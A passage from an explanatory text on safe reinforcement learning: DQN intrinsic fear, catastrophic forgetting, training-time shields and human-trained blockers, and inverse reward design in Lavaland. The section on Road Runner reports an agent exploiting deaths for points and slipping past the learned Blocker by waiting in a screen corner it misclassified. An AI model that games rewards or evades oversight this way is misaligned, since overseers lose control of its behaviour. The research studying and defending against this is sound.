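The noise comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is typically about as large as the move. The reward on each turn equals s, the player's height. If the new position is above 1 or below 0, the player falls, the episode ends and no more reward follows.

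A good policy moves right when the player is below a certain height and left when the player is above it. At 0.99, moving right leads to a fall half the time, while moving left leads to one about 2% of the time. A player who starts at 0.5 and always moves right falls after about 50 turns, with a total reward of about 37. A player who climbs to 0.9 and stays near it collects about 890 in 1,000 turns.

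Lipton and colleagues trained a *deep Q-network*, or DQN, on this game. A DQN is a Q-learning agent that uses a neural network instead of a table, and at the time it was the best-known method for learning Atari games. The agent soon found a nearly optimal threshold, but with further training it alternated between that policy and one that moved right from every position. In every run, the number of falls per turn settled at a rate that more training did not lower.

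### How a safe policy removes the evidence of danger

A DQN learns from a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions. After each step, the program draws a small random batch from the buffer and moves the network's estimates towards the Q-learning targets for that batch. The buffer usually has a fixed size, and new transitions replace the oldest.

Suppose the buffer holds 100,000 transitions and the agent still falls once every 1,000 steps. The buffer then contains about 100 falls, and a batch of 32 includes one roughly every 31 updates. Once the agent has learned to avoid the edge, it adds only safe transitions, and after another 100,000 steps the buffer contains no falls. A larger buffer delays this. Even if the program keeps every transition, once there are 10 million of them, a batch will include one of the 100 falls only about once every 3,100 updates.

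The network meanwhile keeps training on the rest of the hill, where moving right leads to more reward. Moving right is a mistake only in a narrow strip near the edge. Without data from that strip, nothing corrects the estimates there, and updates from lower on the hill can raise them until moving right looks best everywhere. The agent then walks over the edge, new falls enter the buffer, and the cycle repeats.

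Because a network generalises, experience from one place can overwrite what the agent has learned about another. A Q-table would not have this problem, since its entry for the edge would stay the same until the agent returned there.

A much larger penalty for falling does not solve the problem, because the penalty affects the network only through transitions that contain a fall. Raising it from 1 to 1,000 strengthens the correction from each of these transitions, but the network gets no such corrections once they have left the replay buffer.

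Some researchers suspected instead that the trouble arose because Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions chosen by earlier policies, which is a known source of instability. Lipton and colleagues therefore also tested expected SARSA, a related algorithm that evaluates the agent's current policy, and it had the same trouble. They also tried replaying failures more often than other transitions, which should restore the missing data, but this did not improve on the ordinary DQN. The loss of falls from the buffer may therefore be only part of the cause.

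### A second network that predicts danger

Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that learns to recognise the approach to a catastrophe. It works as follows.

1. A *catastrophe detector* reports whether the state that the agent has just reached is a catastrophe. In the Atari games, for example, it reports the loss of a life.
2. After a catastrophe, the program copies the last k states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. The number k is the *fear radius*.
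3. The second network, the *fear model* F, trains on batches drawn half from each buffer. It learns to output 1 for danger states and 0 for safe ones.
4. The program multiplies the fear model's output by a constant λ, the *fear factor*, and subtracts the result from the DQN's target.

The new target for an ordinary step, with the discount factor left out, is

r + max Q(s′,a′) − λF(s′)

For a step that ends in a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. Lipton and colleagues increased λ gradually from zero because this made training more stable.

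The Adventure Seeker experiment used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40. If the agent moves to position 0.97 and the fear model outputs 0.5 there, the training target falls by 20, while the reward for the turn is less than 1. The agent therefore receives a strong penalty while it can still turn back.

The fear model retains what it learned from falls, even if the last one was a million steps ago, because danger states always make up half of its training data. The DQN can still forget, because a safe policy stays out of the danger zone and the DQN's buffer eventually contains few penalised transitions. The agent may then drift towards the edge again, but the penalty begins several steps before the edge, so the agent can relearn from a near miss instead of a fall. This resembles Xia's proposal to punish AIXI as it approached a cliff, except that a network trained on past falls applies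 the punishment, so no person has to watch.

### Results in five environments

Lipton and colleagues compared DQNs with and without the fear model in Adventure Seeker, in the balancing task Cart-Pole, and in three Atari games.

| Environment | What counts as a catastrophe | Fear radius | Result with the fear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | Falling off either end of the hill | 5 | No more falls after at most 14 runs |
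| Cart-Pole | The pole falls or the cart leaves the screen | 20 | Much better than the DQN alone |
| Seaquest | A diver hits a fish or runs out of oxygen | 5 | Higher reward, similar rate of catastrophes |
| Asteroids | A ship hits an asteroid | 5 | Higher reward |
| Freeway | A car hits a chicken crossing the road | 5 | Rapid improvement where the DQN scored zero |

In the Cart-Pole experiments, some agents with a shorter fear radius had only a few hundred catastrophes, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for an ordinary DQN, but others failed. In the failed runs, the fear model gave scores above 0.5 for exactly the last five moves before each catastrophe, when it was too late to save the pole. In the successful runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which distinguished mild danger from imminent danger. A radius of 20 gave the agent earlier warning.

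In Seaquest, the agent with the fear model had fewer catastrophes early in training. Later it accepted more of them in exchange for points, and its overall catastrophe rate was similar to the DQN's. The fear factor in the Atari games was only 0.5. A fear penalty reduces the reward for dangerous actions, but an agent that maximises reward will still take them when the reward outweighs the penalty.

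In Freeway, a chicken scores only when it gets all the way across the road. The DQN explored at random for a few thousand episodes and never scored, so it had no successful policy to forget. The fear model helped because it gave the agent feedback long before the first point. The clearest evidence of repeated catastrophes, and of a remedy for them, comes from the two small problems.

### How much reward the penalty can cost

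The fear penalty changes what the agent maximises, so it could make a worse policy score highest. The final 2018 version of the paper gives an upper bound on how much reward this can lose. Let R(π) be the average reward per step under a policy π, and A(π) the average output of the fear model under that policy. With the penalty, the agent maximises R(π) − λA(π).

Suppose that the policy with the highest original reward, π*, spends at most a fraction ε of its steps in the danger zone. If the fear model outputs at most 1 there and 0 everywhere else, then A(π*) is at most ε, so π* still scores at least R(π*) − λε after the penalty. The policy that is best under the penalty, π_F, must score at least as much. Its original reward cannot be lower than its penalised score, so

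R(π_F) ≥ R(π*) − λε

With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. If the best policy never enters the danger zone, ε is zero and the penalty causes no loss. An earlier version of the paper proved this case.

With the Adventure Seeker setting of λ = 40, the same ε of 1% allows a loss of up to 0.4 per step, a large share of a reward that cannot exceed 1. On the hill, ε may not even be small, because reward rises all the way to the edge and the best policy stays as close to it as the noise safely allows. If false alarms add an average of δ to the fear score of π*, the possible loss rises further, to λ(ε + δ).

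The bound applies to the best policy under the altered reward. It does not guarantee that a DQN will find or keep this policy, and it does not limit the number of catastrophes during training.

### The catastrophes it takes to learn fear

The fear model starts with random weights and an empty danger buffer, so it can learn to predict a catastrophe only after the agent has had one, usually several. In Adventure Seeker, where falls do no harm outside the game, some agents fell about a dozen times before they stopped. Training a delivery robot the same way could destroy a dozen robots, and a self-driving car would have to hit pedestrians to learn to avoid them. Intrinsic fear can reduce how often an agent repeats an accident, but it cannot prevent the first one.

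Somebody must also be able to recognise a catastrophe once it has happened. A lost life in a video game is easy to detect. But a detector covers only the harms its designers anticipated, as with the damage sensors proposed for AIXI. States that lead to any other harm are either labelled safe in the fear model's training data or left out of it.

The method also assumes that the states leading up to a catastrophe are recognisable. For example, a car can hit someone in the next second only if someone is nearby, so the states just before a collision have that in common. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that their method might fail where a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state.

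Even with enough catastrophes to learn from, the fear model's output is not a reliable probability, because half of its training data comes from the danger buffer. Suppose danger states make up 1% of the agent's experience. A state that looks equally typical of both buffers will get a score of about 0.5, although the chance that it is a danger state is only 1%. *EigenSafe* (2025) notes that the scores of more recent learned safety predictors also do not generally match the actual probability of staying safe. Such a score can still help an agent choose which way to turn, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

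### Forgetting in current methods

The DQNs in these 2016 experiments were small, with a single hidden layer of 128 units, and many newer algorithms have since appeared. But forgetting is still common. Sanati and colleagues found it in every deep learning setting they tested, including reinforcement learning.

A simulated parking experiment suggests that a replay buffer can delay forgetting. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents on perpendicular parking for 500,000 steps, then on three other layouts in turn. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which discards its data after each round of updates, lost the first skill soon after the switch. So did Drama, which trains a PPO agent inside a learned model of the environment. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which kept its last million transitions,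 retained the skill until about step 1.25 million, when new data had overwritten half of the transitions from perpendicular parking.

When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four layouts throughout training, the agents learned each layout about as well as agents trained on it alone, so the networks were large enough for all four skills. They also tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. With PPO, average success on earlier tasks, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.90 without this penalty and still fell by 0.76 with its best setting. The researchers changed the task in these experiments, whereas in Adventure Seeker the data changed because the agent improved.

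Language models trained by reinforcement learning can lose data in a way closer to Adventure Seeker. In a common form of this training, the model attempts each task several times, and the program scores each attempt relative to the others. In its catalogue of training failures, *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that if every attempt passes, the scores don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from. One fix it lists is to filter out tasks that are too easy. A model that reliably avoids a mistake may therefore stop getting training that would keep it from making the mistake again.

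*Arctic-SWE* (2026) measured forgetting in a coding agent by retesting it on tasks it had not seen since before training step 350. Between steps 350 and 500, the average reward on these tasks fell by about ten points, and the share that the agent solved in all four attempts dropped from about 0.87 to 0.70. The usual training statistic did not show the decline because it covered only tasks still in use. Part of the decline came from a rise in badly formatted or unfinished attempts, so the agent had not necessarily forgotten how to fix the bugs.

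These experiments measure lost skills, and there is less direct evidence about forgotten dangers. In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024), a network learns from demonstrations which areas an agent must avoid. With an older method, the agent's behaviour came to resemble the demonstrations by iteration 26, but further updates erased part of the learned constraint, and by iteration 30 the agent was entering a forbidden area. Storing and replaying examples from the forbidden areas helped prevent this. In this case the danger predictor itself had forgotten, a possibility Lipton and colleagues allowed for by making their protection conditional on the fear model retaining what it had learned.

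A repeated accident can have other causes. PPO agents sometimes collapse late in training because their networks lose the capacity to learn, as *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) found in Atari games and simulated robots. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found another cause in agents that must keep cost, a separate measure of harm, below a limit. These agents often use a *safety critic*, a second Q-function that estimates future cost instead of future reward. To be safe, the agent picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, which tends to be one whose estimate is too low. For example, suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 9 on average.

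Gao and colleagues gave their agent a memory of recent unsafe states and raised the estimated cost of states that resembled them. This reduced violations in simulated navigation and running tasks. They also tried adding a fixed cost instead, but here too, a larger penalty did not make up for not knowing where the danger was. The agent violated the limit more often with an added cost of 5 than with 3.

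### Learned danger predictors today

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) presents the closest modern counterpart to the fear model, a safety critic that predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright over a fixed number of future steps. The method keeps safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers because falls become rare as the robot improves, and the critic could then become worse at predicting them, a problem identified in 2016. The system combines predictions from several copies of the critic and gives more weight to the pessimistic ones. If the predicted safety is too low, the system changes the robot's action directly, whereas Lipton and colleagues only lowered the reward.

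When Ju and colleagues added noise to the robot's actions, pushed it or put it on uneven ground, it stayed up more often than robots trained with ordinary PPO. The best prediction horizon was 25 steps, or half a second. A horizon of 50 steps was harder to learn and made the system too cautious, which could lower the success rate. Setting the fear radius in Cart-Pole also meant choosing how far ahead to warn of danger, although there the risk was that the warning would come too late. All the falls took place in simulation, so they damaged no real robots.

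Current predictors also miss many dangers. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many random actions an agent can take at each moment before its performance suffers. In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses. A human supervisor who watched only those moments could prevent about half of the losses, but the rest would occur at moments the method had rated safer.

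Newer methods can learn from very little information about each failure. The agents in *Arrive and Survive* (2026) receive only a one-bit signal when a failure ends the episode, but the failures still have to happen. Training on safe behaviour alone leaves a predictor poorly prepared for other behaviour. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives the example of a robot handling a bag. If the safety policy that collects the data never grasps the bag, the critic is trained on few examples of the robot dragging it along a table, even though it has to evaluate that kind of action in use.

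## Agents blocked from fatal mistakes during training

A fear model needs several accidents before it can predict one. A guard checks every action, unlike a mentor, who gives advice when the agent asks. By stopping every harmful action before it reaches the environment, a guard prevents even the first accident, but it also removes the evidence that the action was harmful. The railing in the delivery example was a guard, and the robot that trained behind it overestimated the value of the dangerous route the most. Researchers have built guards for video games and robots, under names such as "shield", "filter" and "blocker".

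### A speed limit in Catcher

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that sits between an agent and its environment and works with any learning algorithm. Its example is a grid with a goal worth +1 and lava pits worth −200. When the agent tries to step into lava, the program blocks the action and returns the agent's current square and a reward of −200 or less. On a small grid, the program can store each blocked step in a table, and the human supervisor can stop watching once the agent has attempted every fatal step.

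The person does not need to know the Q-values exactly. Suppose their estimates are wrong by at most β, and the program blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the best estimate in that state. The best action always passes this test, because at worst its estimate is β too low and another action's is β too high. Every other action that passes is at most 4β worse than the best. With β = 5, the program blocks the lava but may allow an action that is 20 points worse than the best. Abel and colleagues state that the loss in total future reward is at most 4β, but their proof covers only a single action. An agent that makes the largest permitted mistake at every step can lose up to 4β/(1 − γ).

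Researchers tested blocking in Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, which they changed so that moving the paddle above a speed limit brought a large penalty. A program, not a person, blocked any action that would break the limit. During 400,000 actions, averaged across 16 trials, an agent without this protection learned to avoid high speeds and almost caught up with the protected agent, but its total reward was still about five times worse. The blocking continued until the end, so the protected agent could not lose reward by speeding, whatever it had learned.

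### Four and a half hours of human oversight

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), two of the researchers oversaw agents playing three Atari games, which were slowed down so that a person could react. For the first 4.5 hours of training (4 hours in Pong, by their later calculation), the overseer checked every frame. If the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the overseer substituted a safe action and replaced the reward with a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

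Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues defined one for each game. The agent caused a catastrophe in Pong if it moved the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders if it shot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner if it lost a life on the first level. Without oversight, an agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the rate fell from one death in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

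The overseer could prevent all of these catastrophes at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier. Similarly, Abel and colleagues give the example of a fast car that a person has to stop well before it reaches an obstacle.

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received the penalty but were not blocked. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped completely. In Pong, this was due to catastrophic forgetting, which also affected the blocked agent. After mastering the game, the blocked agent still attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 episodes, even though every attempt was penalized. It stopped only when the researchers switched off both its learning and the randomness in its choices. Despite the penalties, the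 agent therefore still needed the guard while it was learning.

### Why Road Runner defeated the Blocker

In Road Runner, a coyote chases the player. Dying at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of the first level, where an agent can score more points than on the unfamiliar second level, so the agent gained from the deaths the Blocker was supposed to prevent. An early Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker did not block this, presumably because the position looked different from its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

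The agent received a penalty only when the Blocker stopped an action. Deaths that the Blocker missed earned the agent extra points and no penalty, so training favoured them. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, which reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to the final 0.0001 per frame. In Pong, the catastrophe was simpler to recognise, and the Blocker stopped even an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

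More complex dangers need more examples, and a person has to watch many safe frames to collect them. In Pong, each observation took 0.8 seconds, one in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 such attempts:

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it tried to enter it in only about one of every 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 attempts from an agent that was this careful from the start would take about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with ledges in many hard-to-reach rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimated that it would take at least a year of watching.

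### Snake with and without a shield

A guard can also use a model of the environment instead of human labels. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) built such a guard, called a shield, for a two-player game of Snake. A snake wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash into it. At each crossing, the shield calculates each available corridor's risk of a collision within a fixed number of steps, assuming the snake plays as safely as possible afterwards. It blocks corridors whose risk is above a threshold. An *informed shield* also gives the agent a reward of −100 for each blocked action.

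In the main comparison, four DQN agents trained for 270,000 steps. They received +10 for an apple, +100 for a win, −50 for a tie and −100 for a loss. Each finished policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield set to a 1% threshold.

| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| 1% threshold, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
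| 1% threshold, −100 per block | 776 | 919 |
| 50% threshold, −100 per block | 741 | 925 |

When the test games had no shield, the agent trained without one was clearly the best. With a shield, it won seven more games than the agent whose training shield gave no penalty, but fewer than both agents with informed shields. These differences may be due to chance, since a score of about 910 wins in 1,000 games has a standard error of about 9. With the shield on, no snake lost through a collision, and all losses occurred because the other snake finished its apples first.

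During training, all three shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded agent. In an experiment with a simpler Q-learning agent, the version trained with a shield won 96 of 100 test games with the shield still in place, while the version trained without one won 54. That agent's only input was the distance to the next apple, so it could not have learned from experience to avoid the other snake.

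### What a blocked action teaches

Suppose a snake can choose between a safe corridor worth 40 points and a shortcut. The shortcut is worth 60 points if the snake gets through, but it has a 30% chance of a collision worth −100. Its true value is 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12, so the snake should take the safe corridor. A shield with a 1% threshold always blocks the shortcut.

If blocks carry no penalty, the snake never receives the −100 for a collision in the shortcut. Its network has to estimate the shortcut's value from similar corridors that the shield left open, and the estimate may be near 60. The snake will then choose the shortcut whenever it reaches this crossing, and only the shield will stop it from entering.

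The outcome is little better if the guard replaces the action without telling the agent. The learning algorithm may credit the result to the action the agent proposed. The shortcut's estimated value settles at 40, the value of the safe corridor the snake actually took, so the snake has no reason to prefer one to the other. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends updating the agent's value estimates using the executed action, not only the unsafe proposal. This removes the false credit, but the agent still doesn't learn how much harm the shortcut would have caused.

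With a penalty of −100 per block, the shortcut's estimated value falls towards −100 and the snake stops choosing it. This is the right decision, even though the shortcut's true value is 12. But suppose another shortcut has a collision risk of only 3%. Its true value is 0.97 × 60 − 0.03 × 100 = 55.2, so the snake should take it. If the shield blocks this shortcut too, the snake learns the same −100. The penalty teaches the agent to avoid whatever the shield blocks, even when the shield is too strict. Könighofer and colleagues found that a strict shield sometimes kept the snake away from its apples, which gave the other snake time to win.

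In the 1,000 games without a shield, the penalty raised wins from 698 to 776 at the same threshold, closing a little under half of the gap to the unshielded agent. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty is harder to learn from than a collision, because it applies to a move that might cause a collision only several moves later. Another possible reason is that a shielded snake rarely gets into tight situations and has little practice at escaping.

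### After the guard is removed

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested the guard and the penalty separately on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The guard was a filter based on a *control barrier function*, which limits the robot's speed towards an obstacle in proportion to the remaining distance. For example, it might allow 2 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, but only 0.5 metres per second at half a metre. If the robot proposes a higher speed, the filter makes the smallest correction that meets the limit. The penalty depended on how far the proposal broke the limit and how much the filter changed it, so it gave the agent more information than a flat −100.

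| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

These figures come from 1,000 random test environments. The robot trained with only the filter did worse without it than a robot that had never had any protection. The data gap explains this result, since the ordinary reward subtracted points for collisions but the filter prevented them during training. Nearly all the safety that remained once the filter was removed came from the penalty, while the filter mainly prevented crashes during training. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both the filter and the penalty, and it then avoided obstacles and climbed real stairs without a filter.

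The method worked less well for several robots at once. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) applied it to three simulated robots crossing an arena. When the robots had momentum and the filter was off, they collided in 23% to 67% of episodes, depending on the number of obstacles and what the robots could observe. With four obstacles, they also reached few of their goals, because every route through the crowd passed close enough to something to incur the penalty.

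In the hardest setting, robots trained with the filter alone collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was turned off. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute part of this to the learning algorithm, which credited the robots' proposed actions with the results of the filter's replacements. A different algorithm that learned only from executed actions reduced the rate to 8%. But with 16 robots in the arena, this version also collided in every episode. The filter had kept crowded near-collisions out of the training data.

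A program supplied the missing data by generating artificial situations in which robots were about to collide, so no robot had to enter them. It calculated what the filter would do in each situation and trained the agents to imitate it. Using only what they could sense nearby, agents trained this way had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter, but they collided in 7% of episodes with 16 robots. On real quadrotors, 17 of 18 flights ended with every drone at its goal and no contact.

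These agents avoided a harm that had never occurred in their training, which is evidence that an agent can learn to avoid damage without experiencing it. The knowledge came from the filter, whose designers had specified which distances and speeds were dangerous.

Gadipudi and colleagues also bound the remaining risk for robots that control their velocity directly. Let ν be the amount by which a robot exceeds the filter's speed limit. The probability of hitting a given obstacle at any one step is then at most

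C × (average of ν²) / (αρ)²

Here ρ is the safety margin around the obstacle, and α is the constant that sets the speed limit for each distance. The average is over the states used for imitation, including the artificial ones. C is the largest ratio, over all kinds of state, of how often the robot visits a state to how often the training program sampled it. If ν is typically 0.001 metres per second, ρ is 0.1 metres, α is 1 per second and C is 10, the bound is 0.1% per step, or 20% over 200 steps, although the true risk may be much lower. If the robot enters a kind of state that the program never sampled, no finite C exists, so there is no bound.

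### Keeping the guard

The snake trained without a shield could learn from collisions because they did no damage. If a harm is unacceptable even once, an agent cannot be trained without a shield, however good its final policy would be. Könighofer and colleagues recommend shielding agents in use, whether or not they were shielded during training. For the snake trained without a shield, adding one afterwards raised wins from 870 to 913.

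Permanent dependence on a safety filter may be acceptable if the filter is reliable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained with a filter can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy, even without information about the filter. The result requires the filter to prevent every violation, restrict the agent no more than necessary, and stay on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies this approach to robots. Because they train and operate with the same filter, they learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

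Leaving out the penalty can also make the task easier to learn. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal while avoiding an opponent, because it did not have to learn how to escape by trial and error. *FAITH* (2026) gives its task policy no reward for safety, so that safety and performance do not compete. The task policy can do without experience of unsafe behaviour, but the filter that protects it is also learned and needs old examples of such behaviour to train on.

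Permanent guards can require a lot of computation or continuous human attention. The time needed to compute the Snake shield grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead, and averages more than 10 seconds per decision at nearly 30 steps. The filter for a team of 20 robots needs every robot's state and proposed action, and takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between decisions. A trained agent needs 0.6 milliseconds to choose its own action. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that robot learning systems with human takeovers generally leave the operator responsible for monitoring the robot, deciding when to intervene and correcting its actions. Its method trains a second agent to do this work, but keeps a human ready to take over.

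## Lava that was absent when the reward was written

The designers of the drones' filter knew that drones could collide, but designers can also overlook a danger. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Once deployed, the robot reaches a field of lava. Her perception software has no category for lava and classifies it arbitrarily, so the reward for entering it is arbitrary too. If that reward is high enough, the robot drives in and is destroyed.

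The reward omits lava because there was none where Alice tested the robot. The conference abstract of *Inverse Reward Design* gives a more ordinary example, in which a reward written for clean roads makes a car drive too fast on snow.

### The written reward as evidence

A robot using *inverse reward design* (IRD) treats the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, whereas a literal robot treats it as the definition of its goal. The evidence applies only to the world Alice had in mind when she wrote the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare IRD to the way people interpret speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

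IRD describes a route ξ by its features φ(ξ), such as the number of grass cells it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights, one for each feature, and the value of a route is the weighted sum w·φ(ξ). Let w̃ be the weights that Alice wrote, w a candidate for the true weights, and M̃ the training world. IRD assumes that

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp( β × E[w·φ(ξ)] )

The expectation E averages over the routes the robot takes in the training world when it optimises w̃. Alice is therefore more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in that world is good by her true standards. The number β measures her skill. At β = 0 she writes rewards at random, and at a very high β she almost always writes one of the best available.

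Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the candidate's prior probability, and φ̃ is the average of the features that w̃ produces in training. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward that Alice could have written. Calculating it exactly would require solving a planning problem for each of those rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. One sums over a random sample of the rewards. The other sums over all possible routes instead, which is like treating the training behaviour as β demonstrations by Alice and inferring her goal from them.

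### Two rewards that agree until there is lava

Suppose Alice gives the target 20 points, each dirt cell −1 and each grass cell −3. In the training world, the robot can cross 8 cells of dirt, which scores 20 − 8 = 12, or 4 cells of grass, which scores 20 − 12 = 8, so it takes the dirt path.

Suppose two candidates for the true reward both match Alice's numbers for the target, dirt and grass, but lava is worth 0 in candidate A and −10 in candidate B. No route in the training world crosses lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero. A and B therefore give every training route the same value, so they have the same likelihood and the same Z. If they were equally probable before, they still are. This would be true even if Alice had entered 0 for lava.

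The training world does provide evidence about grass. Candidate C charges only 1 point per grass cell, which makes the grass route worth 16. Assume that β is 1 and that half of the rewards Alice could have written lead to each route. If A or B is true, the probability that she writes one leading to the dirt path is e¹² / (e¹² + e⁸), or about 98%. If C is true, it is e¹² / (e¹² + e¹⁶), or about 2%. Because she wrote one leading to the dirt path, C becomes about 55 times less probable relative to A. The robot is now fairly sure about grass, but its uncertainty about lava hasn't changed.

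### Planning for the worst case

This uncertainty protects the robot only if it affects which route the robot chooses. After deployment, the robot might have to choose between a direct route that crosses 3 cells of dirt and 1 of lava, and a detour that crosses 10 cells of dirt.

| How the robot scores a route | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A (lava = 0) | 17 | 10 | Direct |
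| Candidate B (lava = −10) | 7 | 10 | Detour |
| Average, with A and B equally probable | 12 | 10 | Direct |
| Worst case | 7 | 10 | Detour |

A robot that maximises the average reward drives through the lava unless B has a probability above 70%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average is the same as planning with a single reward function made of the average weights, so the robot's plan does not reflect its uncertainty. If the prior for lava is symmetric around zero, the average weight is 0 and the robot behaves as though Alice had declared lava harmless.

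They therefore use a risk-averse planner, which scores each route by the lowest value that any candidate gives it. A robot with this planner takes the detour even if B has a probability of only 1%. If the true reward is among the candidates, the chosen route is really worth at least 10, because the planner never chooses a route with a worse worst case than the detour's. This guarantee does not hold if the true reward is missing.

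When many rewards are possible, the robot has to work with a random sample of them, and its behavior depends on whether it takes the worst case for the whole route or for each cell. Suppose one sampled reward scores lava at −10 and ice at +10, and another has the two numbers reversed. A route that crosses one cell of each scores 0 under both rewards, so a planner that takes the worst case for the whole route gives it no penalty. A planner that takes the worst case for each cell scores both cells at −10, for a total of −20. In a preliminary comparison, the cell-by-cell planner was substantially more robust.

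The planner also needs a common reference point for the rewards it compares. Suppose one reward values two routes at 5 and 3, and another values them at 2 and 4. The worst cases are 2 and 3, so the planner picks the second route. Adding 10 to both values under the second reward doesn't change which route that reward favors, but the worst cases become 5 and 3, so the planner switches to the first route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the starting state, the average features from training, and all the other possible routes. Setting the starting state to zero makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps still offered routes much like the familiar ones.

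### Four versions of Lavaland

The main experiment took place in Lavaland, a simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps contained 5% lava. There were four versions.

| Version | What the robot observes | How lava misleads a literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | The written weight for lava is arbitrary |
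| Reward hacking | Indicators from two sensors that always agree in training | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no indicator for lava | A reward fitted to the other terrains gives lava an arbitrary score |
| Classifier | The same numbers, sorted into dirt, grass or target | The classifier may label a lava cell as the target |

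In the raw-observation version, a program standing in for Alice fitted a linear reward with 50 weights to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. Many other sets of weights would have produced the same behaviour in training but scored lava very differently, so the IRD robot could be uncertain about lava without having a category for it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a literal robot with two risk-averse IRD robots, one for each approximation of Z, and measured the share of runs that entered lava. They published these shares only as a bar chart, without exact figures. They report that IRD reliably avoided the lava in the two versions with terrain indicators, and that the results with raw observations were similar. The classifier version was much harder for every robot. A test map has many lava cells, so the classifier had a good chance of mistaking at least one for the target.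 The IRD robots also had to plan with the classifier's labels, which made it harder to work out where they should be uncertain.

None of the robots in this comparison combined IRD with planning for the average, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the inference and how much from the risk aversion. The written rewards also came from programs. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), called the tests "simple toy MDPs" (MDPs are the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning tasks) and asked for a real-world test with rewards from a person.

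### Gold looks as dangerous as lava

The IRD robot avoids lava even though nobody told it that lava is harmful and neither it nor Alice had ever encountered any. This does not refute the claim that damage must be experienced to matter, because the robot does not distinguish lava from a harmless novelty. A delivery robot that planned this way would refuse an unfamiliar ramp as well as the stairs, so it would fail the test of selective avoidance. It would have learned where its reward function is unreliable, but not how harmful a fall is.

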